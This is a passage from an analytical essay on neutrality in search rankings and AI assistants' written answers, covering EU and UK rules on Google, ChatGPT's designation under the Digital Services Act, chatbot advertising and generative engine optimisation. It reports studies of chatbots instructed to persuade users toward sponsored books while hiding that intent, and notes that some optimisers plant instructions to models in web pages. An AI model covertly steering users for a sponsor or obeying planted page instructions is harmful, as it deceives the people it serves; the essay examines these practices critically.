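Outside values can enter a ranking in two ways. In Phillips-Brown's terms, a value *overrides* relevance when it causes a less relevant page to rank above a more relevant one, and *complements* relevance when it helps to choose among weightings that relevance leaves open. Only complementing is inevitable. Suppose a search engine's operators support a politician, Ms F, and push a newspaper's exposé about her far down the results for "Ms. F scandal". The exposé is plainly among the most relevant pages, so party loyalty has overridden relevance, which the operators could have avoided by leaving the exposé near the top.

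Since a ranking must rely on some value besides relevance, a critic has to object to the particular value or to its effects. In an example adapted from Phillips-Brown, an operator weights popularity heavily because doing so saves computing power. If Black-run businesses tend to be less popular than white-run ones, this weighting pushes them down the results. A critic can then ask whether saving computing power is a legitimate reason to choose a weighting, and whether anyone should accept the resulting ranking.

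An operator accused of overriding relevance can reply that it only weighted relevance differently. Grimmelmann points out that when Google puts its own maps on the results page, it favours its own service but also saves users a click. He also defends penalties on price comparison sites, many of which he describes as near-copies that insert themselves between shoppers and shops. The US Federal Trade Commission dropped its investigation of Google in 2013 after finding that the disputed changes could plausibly have improved the results, but the European Commission fined the company in 2017.

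*What to Do About Google?*, in Communications of the ACM, applies the duty of loyalty to this dispute. Under that duty, a more practical test is whether the company knowingly gave users something worse. Investigators could look for evidence in internal experiments and ratings without having to define a perfect ranking. The test would miss a company that avoided finding out what users preferred.

Operators can also disclose their aims even when they cannot rank neutrally. Phillips-Brown distinguishes the aim an operator states from the one it intends. An operator might claim that its search engine aims at relevance while secretly using it to serve a political party. If it buries pages that would embarrass the party, it follows its intended aim but not its stated one. Users know and rely on only the stated aim, so it is the better standard for judging their complaints.

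An operator can also change its stated aim. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. A Google spokesperson defended the result by explaining that algorithms calculate a page's relevance, and a denial is relevant in the narrow sense that it proposes an answer. Google later demoted the page because it was false. Demoting a page for being false applies a value outside the search engine's aim if that aim is only relevance, but not if it also includes truth. Google's current instructions to raters require accurate information for a high grade.

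A search engine that openly promised to list its own shop first would be neutral by the standard of its stated aim, but rivals could still object. This is one reason European and British competition rules deal with such favouritism directly.

Operators can leave some of the weighting to users. One proposal would have let people choose whose maps and news appeared in Google's results. Grimmelmann found the idea elegant but doubted that it would work well, because Google also has to judge when a map would be useful and how good it is likely to be relative to other results. It cannot make those comparisons with services that outsiders plug in. Any such system also needs a default, which will apply to everyone who never changes the settings.

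### Neutrality in a written answer

Phillips-Brown notes that the same argument applies to search engines that use generative AI to answer queries directly. It applies more strongly there, because relevance leaves more choices open in writing an answer than in ranking pages. For "hurricane", a search engine puts one of the two pages first, and the child can still open both. A generative assistant that retrieves both pages has to combine them, so the weighting determines what the answer includes, what comes first, how much space each subject gets and which words describe it.

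A hundred-word answer might cover both how hurricanes form and Hurricane Katrina, but a thirty-word answer would probably have to omit one. A length limit therefore works like the bottom of the first page of search results, except that there is no second page. The reader can ask a follow-up question, but only about something she knows or suspects is missing.

Order and emphasis matter even when an answer omits nothing. "It is safe for the baby, though it may reduce your milk" and "It may reduce your milk, though it is safe for the baby" give a nursing mother the same two facts about Sudafed, but the first mainly reassures her and the second mainly warns her. If her question doesn't show which concern matters more to her, the medical evidence can't determine which fact should come first.

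Ranking has no real counterpart to word choice, since a search engine lists pages in their publishers' words. But an assistant can report a hurricane's deaths as a single total, or explain how unequally they fell across racial and economic groups. Both accounts may be accurate and relevant, but they give readers different ideas of what kind of disaster it was.

Relevance alone is also not enough for a system that makes its own statements. An assistant has to be truthful, and users generally want it to be brief and clear. Phillips-Brown shows that multiple aims create the same difficulty as multiple dimensions. In his example, an algorithm scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and their risk of fleeing, and neither aim determines how much weight the other should get. An assistant that aims to be accurate and brief faces this problem whenever a qualification would make a sentence more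 accurate but longer.

A model may word its answer differently each time someone asks, but that variation doesn't make it neutral either. As with the newspaper's draw, the answers vary within set odds, which here come from the model's training and instructions. An assistant that leads with Katrina in nine answers out of ten is still not neutral.

The distinction between overriding and complementing still holds, although overriding can be harder to see. An assistant asked about Ms F could describe her career for three paragraphs and then mention in its last sentence that "critics allege" misconduct. This would bury the exposé as effectively as a search engine that ranked it 70th, even though the answer included it.

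A tester can expose this by changing one detail. They could give the assistant the same evidence about a politician from the other party and see whether the scandal appears earlier in the answer or "allege" becomes "reveal". For a product, they could change only the name of the company that owns it. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal weighting, because the test only compares two answers from the same system. The test would miss an assistant that buried every politician's scandals, and it is harder to apply to contested political questions, where the two sides' evidence is rarely the same.

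Users can control what a written answer emphasizes more easily than they can control the order of a ranked list. A child who tells an assistant that she is writing a school report on how hurricanes form has given a purpose that her one-word query lacked. If she gives no purpose, the assistant can add a sentence offering to cover famous storms or the damage they cause, which partly replaces the other links on a results page.

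Disclosure is harder for assistants than for search engines. A search company can list its ranking factors and their weights, even if it keeps them secret from spammers. An assistant's developer doesn't set a number for how much of an answer about hurricanes should go to Katrina. The developer can publish the aims and instructions it gave the model, but these will not reveal every tendency the model acquired in training. Someone has to measure the rest, for instance by asking the assistant about hurricanes a thousand times and counting how often each subject appears, how early, and at what length.

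## Equal treatment of sources and of the operator's own services

If relevance alone does not settle how some results should be ranked, a regulator that ordered a search engine to rank neutrally would have to decide how much popularity or detail should count. European and British regulators have adopted a narrower rule, equal treatment, which prohibits specific considerations, such as payment or ownership, from affecting ranking. A regulator can enforce this rule without knowing the ideal order of results, because it only has to show that a prohibited consideration affected the ranking.

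The equal-treatment rule mainly protects websites and competing services. Searchers benefit indirectly if better services win more visits. The rule worked for search partly because rivals appeared on the same page, where anyone could compare their positions, but an assistant's written answer may name only one of them.

### The European decision on Google Search

The EU's Digital Markets Act governs "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar services from other companies, a practice known as self-preferencing. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule and fined Google €460 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google put its own services at the top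 of the page or gave them richer visuals and filters, and did not give similar services the same prominence. The rest of the €890 million was for a separate breach in Google's app store.

The decision itself, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the Commission's three-part test:

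1. Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Much depends on what counts as a distinct service. In EU law, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box on the results page is a distinct service if it lets users do something else, such as compare hotels before booking, translate a phrase or play solitaire. It is also distinct if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources. The sports results met this second condition because Google mostly licenses the data from particular companies.

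The Commission's finding did not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The Commission noted that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and left the matter to further talks. The test would be hard to apply to them. An overview that summarises openly crawled pages looks like part of the search engine, so it might fail the first condition. An overview written mostly from licensed data, or one that let users compare and book hotels, would look more like the services in the decision. A hotel comparison site could then argue that the overview competes with it.

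Google changed its European results pages on 8 September. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with less detail and then a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants. Google removed features from the carousel, including real-time prices. An unnamed Google official called this the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's 29 years. Stanciuc points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google, which has an interest in making the rule look harmful. Still, travellers who relied on the real-time prices no longer have them.

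The episode also shows that an operator can comply with an equal-treatment rule by making its own service worse. An assistant's developer could do the same by leaving its own map or live prices out of an answer. The user would get less information, and rivals would gain little unless the answer mentioned them.

### The UK's fair ranking requirement

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, imposes a fair ranking requirement that expressly covers generative search features and takes effect on 17 December 2026.

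The requirement applies to results shown to people in the UK. It covers how Google ranks and presents organic results in the ordinary list, AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also covers how Google ranks organic results relative to those AI features, including whether an overview belongs above the list. It does not cover paid results.

**Forbidden considerations.** Google must use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It may not take into account whether a publisher, meaning anyone who makes content available on the web:

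- advertises on Google;
- has other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google;
- has opted out of generative search features or of Google services outside search;
- has exercised legal or contractual rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies.

The ban on considering commercial arrangements matters especially for written answers, because AI companies pay some publishers for content. Some respondents to the Competition and Markets Authority's consultation wanted the text to mention AI licences by name, but the authority's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for its decision, states that the existing wording was sufficient. A licence could still help a publisher even if Google ignored it when ranking. If the licence gave the model the full text of the publisher's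 articles while other newspapers kept theirs behind a paywall, the model might use the publisher's articles more often simply because they contained more detail.

For up to six months after a new feature's UK launch, Google may depart from the rule about its own products, but only as far as it must to learn how useful the feature is. It still may not reward advertisers or other partners. Google asked for the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and to be able to extend it just by notifying the CMA, but the CMA requires its approval for either. Google may therefore need approval to use the exemption for a redesigned AI Mode, depending on whether the redesign counts as a new feature or an improvement. Small tests before launch are exempt from the whole requirement.

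Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy. It must give 15 business days' notice of other changes that it can explain and that may shift rankings significantly. The CMA gives the example of BERT, a language model that Google added to search in 2019. Google does not have to announce minor improvements or reveal information that would help people manipulate the results.

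The words "can explain" are hard to apply to generative features. If Google replaces the model behind AI Overviews, it can explain that the new model is more accurate, but it may not know why that model cites fewer regional newspapers. The notice does not settle whether such a change requires a warning.

**Complaints.** Publishers can tell Google that an announced change is harming a UK market in a way that the change's purpose does not explain. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. A complaint solely about one site's fall relative to another does not qualify. Individual publishers can ask Google to reconsider a penalty its staff imposed manually, and Google must offer a dispute settlement process to those it has manually excluded from its index. Foundem could not have used either process, because an automatic filter demoted it.

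Site owners also find it harder to know when to complain about a written answer than about a search ranking. They can look up their site's rank for a query, but a written answer to the same query may include the site one day and omit it the next.

Travel companies including Skyscanner and Trainline asked the CMA to define "objective" in the requirement, and some respondents wanted criteria that outsiders could verify. The CMA decided that the word's ordinary meaning was clear enough. But choosing how to weight pages involves a value judgement, even if Google applies the same weighting to every page. The word can therefore rule out special treatment more easily than it can identify the right criteria.

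The notice also does not define what it means to rank a result inside a written answer. It could mean the order of the links, the choice of pages the model reads, or how much of each page it uses. The CMA expects Google to explain how it will prevent discrimination in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so Google will write the first working definition. The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's starting position. After Google objected, the CMA settled for an implementation plan and regular compliance reports from the company, although it can still demand evidence and open investigations.

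### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European decision and the British requirement bind only Google. But on 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce risks to the public, including risks to minors and elections.

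These duties may affect how ChatGPT chooses its sources, although they do not include a rule on equal treatment. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the act lists media pluralism among the risks. They conclude that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Before the designation, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send people to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot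 like Grok, which is built into a social network. Different rules could therefore apply to two assistants that give the same answer.

It is also unclear who counts as a search user. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. It argues that everyone who uses ChatGPT should count, because the model itself determines when to search.

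Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it doesn't search, because the model retrieves knowledge stored during training much as a search engine retrieves results from its index. That may be a good reason to regulate the risks of its answers, but it does not help with equal treatment of sources because, as they accept, such knowledge can no longer be traced to particular sources. An investigator can ask why ChatGPT preferred one retrieved page to another, but when it hasn't searched there are no pages to compare. Investigators can still test for self-preferencing, since a model can recommend its developer's products without searching.

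Reports differ on when OpenAI's duties begin. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives the end of November 2026, but also says that the company has four months, which would run to the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives "by January 2027". The law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that the four months run from the date OpenAI received notification, so January is the date to rely on.

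The Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI among the services it covers, but it does list search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think the Commission could later designate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper, if OpenAI meets that law's more demanding tests. Article 6(5), which bans self-preferencing, would then apply.

### Exposure in a list and in an answer

Equal treatment limits the reasons for preferring one source to another. It doesn't guarantee any source an audience, which matters more in a written answer than in a list.

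Suppose two websites have relevance scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for a query. A common estimate of the attention, or exposure, that a search result gets at rank r is 1/log₂(r + 1). The first result then gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.63. If an assistant writes its answer from only the more relevant source, the exposures are 1 and 0.

| Arrangement | Exposure of the source scoring 0.51 | Exposure of the source scoring 0.49 |
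|---|---|---|
| List in order of relevance | 1 | 0.63 |
| Answer using the better source | 1 | 0 |
| Answer choosing at random, in proportion to relevance | 0.51 on average | 0.49 on average |

A gap of 0.02 between the two sites' scores could easily be a scoring error, yet it alone determines which site the single-source answer uses. An operator that applied the same criteria to both sites would still have treated them equally.

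By the same arithmetic, a hidden preference is more valuable to the operator in an answer than in a list. If the operator owned the weaker site and added 0.03 to its score, that site would lead by 0.52 to 0.51. The rival's exposure would fall from 1 to 0.63 in a list, but to 0 in the answer. Because the two sites were nearly tied, nothing in the answer would look wrong.

One remedy is to rotate sources by choosing between them at random, in proportion to their relevance. In this example, rotation barely affects quality, because the average relevance of the source used falls only from 0.51 to 0.51² + 0.49², or about 0.50. But two people who ask the same question would get answers from different sources half the time. Rotation lowers quality much more when one source is clearly better. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, average relevance would fall from 0.8 to 0.68, so an assistant should rotate only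 among sources that are nearly tied.

When an assistant alternates between sources, the inconsistency matters more if they contain different information. A nursing mother who asks about pseudoephedrine loses nothing if two health sites carry the same leaflet. But if only one includes the fact that the drug can reduce milk supply, alternating would hide this from about half the people who ask, so the assistant should use both sites.

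Recommendations are harder, because a shopper who asks twice which headphones to buy and gets two different answers may reasonably trust neither. The assistant could keep its choice fixed for each user and vary it only between users, or it could name both products and say that they are about equally good. Naming both is the most honest option and usually adds only a sentence.

Rotation also makes favouritism harder to detect. A source that should appear in 51% of answers would appear in at least 60 out of 100 by chance about one time in twenty, so a tester would need several hundred answers to detect a modest bias with confidence. As with the newspaper's draw, the operator must first decide whether to rotate among pages, publishers or owners.

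### Which sources assistants select

Most answers with web access cite more than one page, so the single-source case is an extreme. But an assistant may cite a page without using it. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work for a Beijing technology company, put 614 queries to the Chinese assistants Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They ran each query three times on each assistant's website and three times in its app, and analysed 160,860 citations. Nearly 40% never appeared in the body of the answer.

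Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited material appeared in the answers. The number of separate sources mentioning a brand best predicted whether it appeared. This is a sensible signal, since several independent recommendations are better evidence than one, but it favours companies that are already widely discussed, much as counting backlinks did in early search engines. It can also be manipulated, because a company could pay for dozens of pages that mention it. Zhen and colleagues cite an audit of four generative search engines by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in which about 16% of the cited sources were themselves AI-generated.

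Evidence from English-language systems also suggests that exposure is concentrated. Kumar (2026), quoted by Zhen and colleagues, found that global household names appeared in 73% of relevant AI answers on the first run, established mid-market and regional brands in 44%, and niche and small brands in 11%. Alipour and colleagues (2026), also quoted by Zhen and colleagues, found that citations favoured already prominent voices and warned that this could entrench incumbents.

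These gaps do not prove unequal treatment. A famous brand may suit more of the people who ask, so an assistant could produce the same figures while applying one standard to everyone. Not all the evidence shows a preference for prominent sources, either. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews often cite sites that are missing from the first page of ordinary results, and some of those may be small sites that a searcher would never have reached.

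Two of the Chinese findings suggest that an equal treatment rule could be hard to enforce. First, about 13% of the brand appearances in answers had no match in the material cited at the time. Some of these brands may have come from the model's training, and a rule about ranking retrieved pages would not affect those. Second, an assistant's website and app shared only about half of their source domains for the same queries, so a regulator that tested only the website could miss favouritism in the app.

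None of these figures shows whether payment or ownership influenced the selection. To find out, an investigator would need to see the pages the assistant retrieved and rejected, as well as those it cited, or rerun the query with a different apparent owner for a source. European law may make some of this evidence available. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its rights under the Digital Services Act to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI on the same basis.

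### "Assistant neutrality" and its critics

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes "assistant neutrality", a rule that avoids ranking altogether. Under it, users could easily change which assistant a phone's button or wake word opens. Assistants would disclose the sources they relied on, with links where feasible. Rival developers could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms, and the public would see figures on how well companies complied. She argues that US regulators could pursue these aims under the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers.

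The proposal addresses a form of favouritism that rules about results pages don't cover. If a phone's button always opens its maker's preferred assistant, users get that assistant without comparing its answers with others. The proposal is weaker on favouritism within answers. Srinivasan expects attribution to deter hidden self-preferencing, and it would let outsiders count how often an assistant cites its owner's sites. But one of the figures she suggests publishing is the share of answers that include attributed sources, and an assistant could score 100% by always citing its owner.

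Critics of search neutrality would object to going any further. *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?*, a 2012 law review article by Manne and Wright, argues that favouring one's own content is usually a product of competition. A company that owns both a search engine and a map service may serve people better by joining them. The article adds that supporters of neutrality compare real search engines with an ideal that no company or regulator could achieve. Manne and Wright disclose a grant from the International Center for Law & Economics, which has received money from Google.

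Their argument is a good reason to ask whether a particular preference harms users, and the missing prices on Google's European pages partly support it. It is less persuasive as a defence of every preference. For example, demoting a site because its owner refused to advertise does not help the user.

A different objection rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Manne and Wright note that early courts treated search results as protected speech, citing *Langdon v. Google* and *KinderStart v. Google*. The court in the Search King case took the same view. On this view, a government that ordered Google to rank a rival higher would be dictating what Google says.

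This objection would apply more strongly to some rules than to others. An order to mention a competitor would directly interfere with the content of an answer. A ban on considering whether a website advertises leaves the operator free to recommend whatever it judges best, and Srinivasan's switchable button does not affect the answer. A duty to cite sources falls in between, since it compels the company to add words but not to change its opinion.

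The constitutional argument also concerns what governments may order. It would protect a ranking designed to punish a rival as fully as an honest one, so users can't infer from it which kind they are getting. A developer that values its editorial freedom could still publish the CMA's list of forbidden considerations as its own policy and let outsiders test its answers against that list.

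## Separating paid content from answers

A search engine operator can rank all organic results by the same criteria and still sell space beside them. The norm for paid content therefore requires that people can tell what someone paid for and that payment does not change the organic results.

In the 1998 paper that introduced Google, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over searchers. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They doubted that an engine selling phone advertisements could justify that result to the advertisers.

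In 2002, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised search companies to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones. They wrote again in 2013 because the labels and shading had become harder to notice, and added that paid results should remain distinguishable whatever form search took in future. The letters were guidance, but they were based on a law that prohibits deceptive practices. The UK's fair ranking requirement does not cover paid results, so it is no substitute for distinguishing them clearly.

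A company can spend money in three ways to influence what an assistant's users see. A headphone maker, for example, can buy a labelled advertisement beside the answer. It can pay the operator to have the assistant recommend its headphones in the answer itself. Or it can publish pages designed for the model to retrieve and repeat, without paying the operator.

Payment can also change an answer without adding a brand name. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) distinguishes four levels of influence: naming a product, framing a whole category favourably, steering the user towards an action, and shaping preferences over time. For example, an answer about back pain that discusses office chairs at length and barely mentions exercise would help every chair maker without naming a product that could be labelled.

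### How assistants carry advertising in 2026

The main services have mostly kept to advertisements beside the answer. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official documents as of May 2026.

| Service | Paid content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer, on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
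| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, though conversations may help to target advertisements elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product cards with a purchase button; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None, and no unsolicited product placements |

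Google brought advertisements to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). These advertisements come from the same campaigns and auctions as those in ordinary search. An advertisement within an overview is closer to the model's words than one below a chatbot's reply, so readers need a clearer label to tell it apart from the answer.

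OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which advertisements do not influence answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, which has no access to them by default. They may not appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so a nursing mother who asks about Sudafed should not see one.

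The content of the conversation, in turn, helps determine which advertisement appears. In February OpenAI said it would put the most relevant advertisement first, but according to its current help page, advertisers' bids also count. Qiu and Mei describe the mechanism as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which a high bid can lose to a more relevant advertisement. Using the conversation and bids to choose advertisements does not breach answer independence.

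ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Its ads reached 31 European countries in late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By the end of that month, annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

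ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe later than in other markets, partly because European data protection law generally requires explicit consent for personalised targeting, as Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* explains. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, though advertisements there can still match the current conversation. How regulators would treat advertising in chatbots was unclear at launch, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

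### What an outsider could check

Anyone with a free account can check whether advertisements carry labels, sit apart from the answer and stay away from health questions. Answer independence is harder to verify, because it concerns what the model would have written without the advertising. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as exactly that difference:

Influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

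Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or the user selects it, under a commercial intervention π. The second term is the same probability without the intervention.

ChatGPT's free plan allows a rough version of this comparison, because users can switch off advertisements if they accept lower limits and fewer features. A tester could ask accounts with and without advertisements the same shopping questions and count how often each advertiser's product appears in the answers. A difference would be a warning sign. But if OpenAI had trained the model to favour large advertisers, both accounts would get the same slanted answers and the test would not detect the bias.

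An experiment with real campaigns could detect that. Researchers could recruit several dozen small brands, advertise a random half of them, and track how often ChatGPT mentions each brand over the following months. If the unadvertised brands appeared in 10% of answers and the advertised ones in 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if answers about the same brand tended to be similar. The experiment would still not detect favours that OpenAI reserved for its biggest customers.

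OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. Trust is also weak evidence that answers are independent of advertising, since people may trust an answer because they have not noticed the advertising in it.

### When the answer does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well people notice and resist such advertising. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose, from a real catalogue, a book they would receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot running one of five leading models.

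| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that moved them up the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent and no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

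Random choice would have produced 20%. The search page and the neutral chatbot did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so a conversational format alone did little to sell the sponsored books. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. This supports the distinction that OpenAI and others have drawn between an advertisement beside an answer and one inside it.

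Labeling the sponsored books lowered the share of participants who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Some people may have seen the labels without thinking of them as bias, so the score probably understates how many knew about the sponsorship. But if they did know, many of them still chose a sponsored book.

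Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups exposed to persuasion and hardly changed in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest, but it amounts to between an eighth and a sixth of those who had kept their book.

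The stakes were low, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or would otherwise sell badly, and then the same persuasion would do more harm.

People also missed advertising in an earlier experiment. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked relevant products into its replies, and assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Even with labels, 49% did not notice any advertising. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies with none, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it labelled them. An operator that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have a reason to remove the labels.

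Several participants asked the chatbot about its advertising instead of clicking on the disclosure. When users ask ChatGPT about an advertisement, it cannot see the advertisement unless they share it.

Rating an advertisement separately from the rest of a reply can help a little, because it keeps an attractive advertisement from raising the score for usefulness. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks raters to compare two versions of a reply and separately judge how visible the advertisement is, how useful the rest of the reply remains, and which version feels more trustworthy. But raters can't mark a reply down for influence they don't notice, so their judgements can't replace a comparison with an answer written without payment.

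### Writing pages for models to pick up

Companies that do not pay the operator can still try to get into its answers. Specialists call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of adapting pages to rank well. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, describe how commercial firms go about it:

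1. They use a language model to generate many ways in which people might ask about the client's kind of product.
2. They write text that closely resembles those questions, so that the assistant's search is more likely to retrieve it.
3. They add material meant to make the model favour the product once it has read the page.
4. They publish the text on the client's site and on outside sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit.
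5. They put the questions to live assistants repeatedly, record how often the product appears, and adjust the text.

A small gain in a page's retrieval score can have a large effect, because an assistant typically passes only a fixed number of top pages to the model. If it passes ten, a page that rises from eleventh to tenth becomes part of the evidence for the answer.

Some of this helps users. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications and genuine test results gives the model better material. Wen and colleagues reserve the word "malicious" for those who invent statistics or endorsements, or plant instructions to the model in their pages. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) report that a much-cited experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding quotations, statistics and citations could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%, with especially strong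 gains for low-ranked sites. These techniques could benefit small companies as easily as dishonest ones.

Chen and Chen also found that AI search services strongly favor independent media and reviews over companies' own pages. This protects users only while the reviews are independent, and it gives companies a reason to pay for reviews that look independent.

A web page may label a headphone review "sponsored" or note that the site earns money from its links. An assistant may retrieve only the paragraph that praises the headphones, without the disclosure. Even if it retrieves the whole page, it may summarise the praise and omit the disclosure, since the user asked about headphones. Its answer can then match the source and still mislead the reader about who is recommending the product.

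Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, divide this problem into four yes-or-no judgements: whether the source has a relevant relationship with the product's maker, whether the answer adopts the source's claim, whether the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim, and whether the answer adequately discloses the relationship. An answer has a material omission if the first three are true and the last is false. If any of the four is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so a lack of evidence about payment never counts as proof of independence. They have tested the logic only on artificial records, so nobody yet knows how reliably people or software could make these judgements about real answers.

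Wen and colleagues want assistants to include such disclosures in their answers, and policymakers to extend the FTC's approach to assistants. Critics reply that the labels would often be wrong and would make readers distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues therefore propose labelling only on clear evidence, such as a sponsorship tag in the page's code or a tracking code in its links. This would reduce false alarms, but it would burden honest publishers most, because a publisher that concealed a payment would leave no tag to find. The proposal depends on its companion measure of demoting or excluding sources caught hiding commercial influence.

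### A recommendation that earns a commission

The search norm of separating paid content from results applies almost unchanged to advertisements beside a chatbot's answer, because the page still has room for a separate, labelled box. This norm is also easier to apply than relevance or full neutrality because, as with equal treatment, an investigator only has to show that payment changed the answer.

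The norm has to be stricter, though, once payment can change the answer. Search engines could sell a place in the results and label it because the label applied only to that item. In a written answer, payment can affect which products the model evaluates, how favorably it describes them and which drawbacks it omits, and no label can show the reader what the answer would have been without the payment. Grimmelmann would let users waive an adviser's duty to avoid conflicts of interest with informed consent. But most of the participants whom Salvi and colleagues had warned still chose a sponsored book, so a warning is a poor basis for assuming that users have consented to persuasion.

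Suppose an assistant recommends a pair of headphones, links to a shop and earns 5% of the sale, while its operator truthfully says that no manufacturer has bought an advertisement. The assistant recommends a certain pair in 50 of 100 answers when no product earns a commission, and in 62 of 100 when that pair earns one. If the gap persists over enough trials, the commission is changing the advice, and a note saying "we may earn a commission" does not excuse it.

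A uniform commission rate would remove the operator's reason to prefer one brand over another at the same price, but the operator would still earn £15 on a £300 pair, only £3 on a £60 pair, and nothing if the assistant told the user to repair her old pair. A tester who only swapped two brands' commission rates would miss this bias, so the comparison has to include a version of the assistant with no commissions. It should also include products from shops that pay no commission, in case the operator never lets the model consider them.

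Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models and found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations. But shoppers have to think to ask, and those who trust the assistant most are probably the least likely to.

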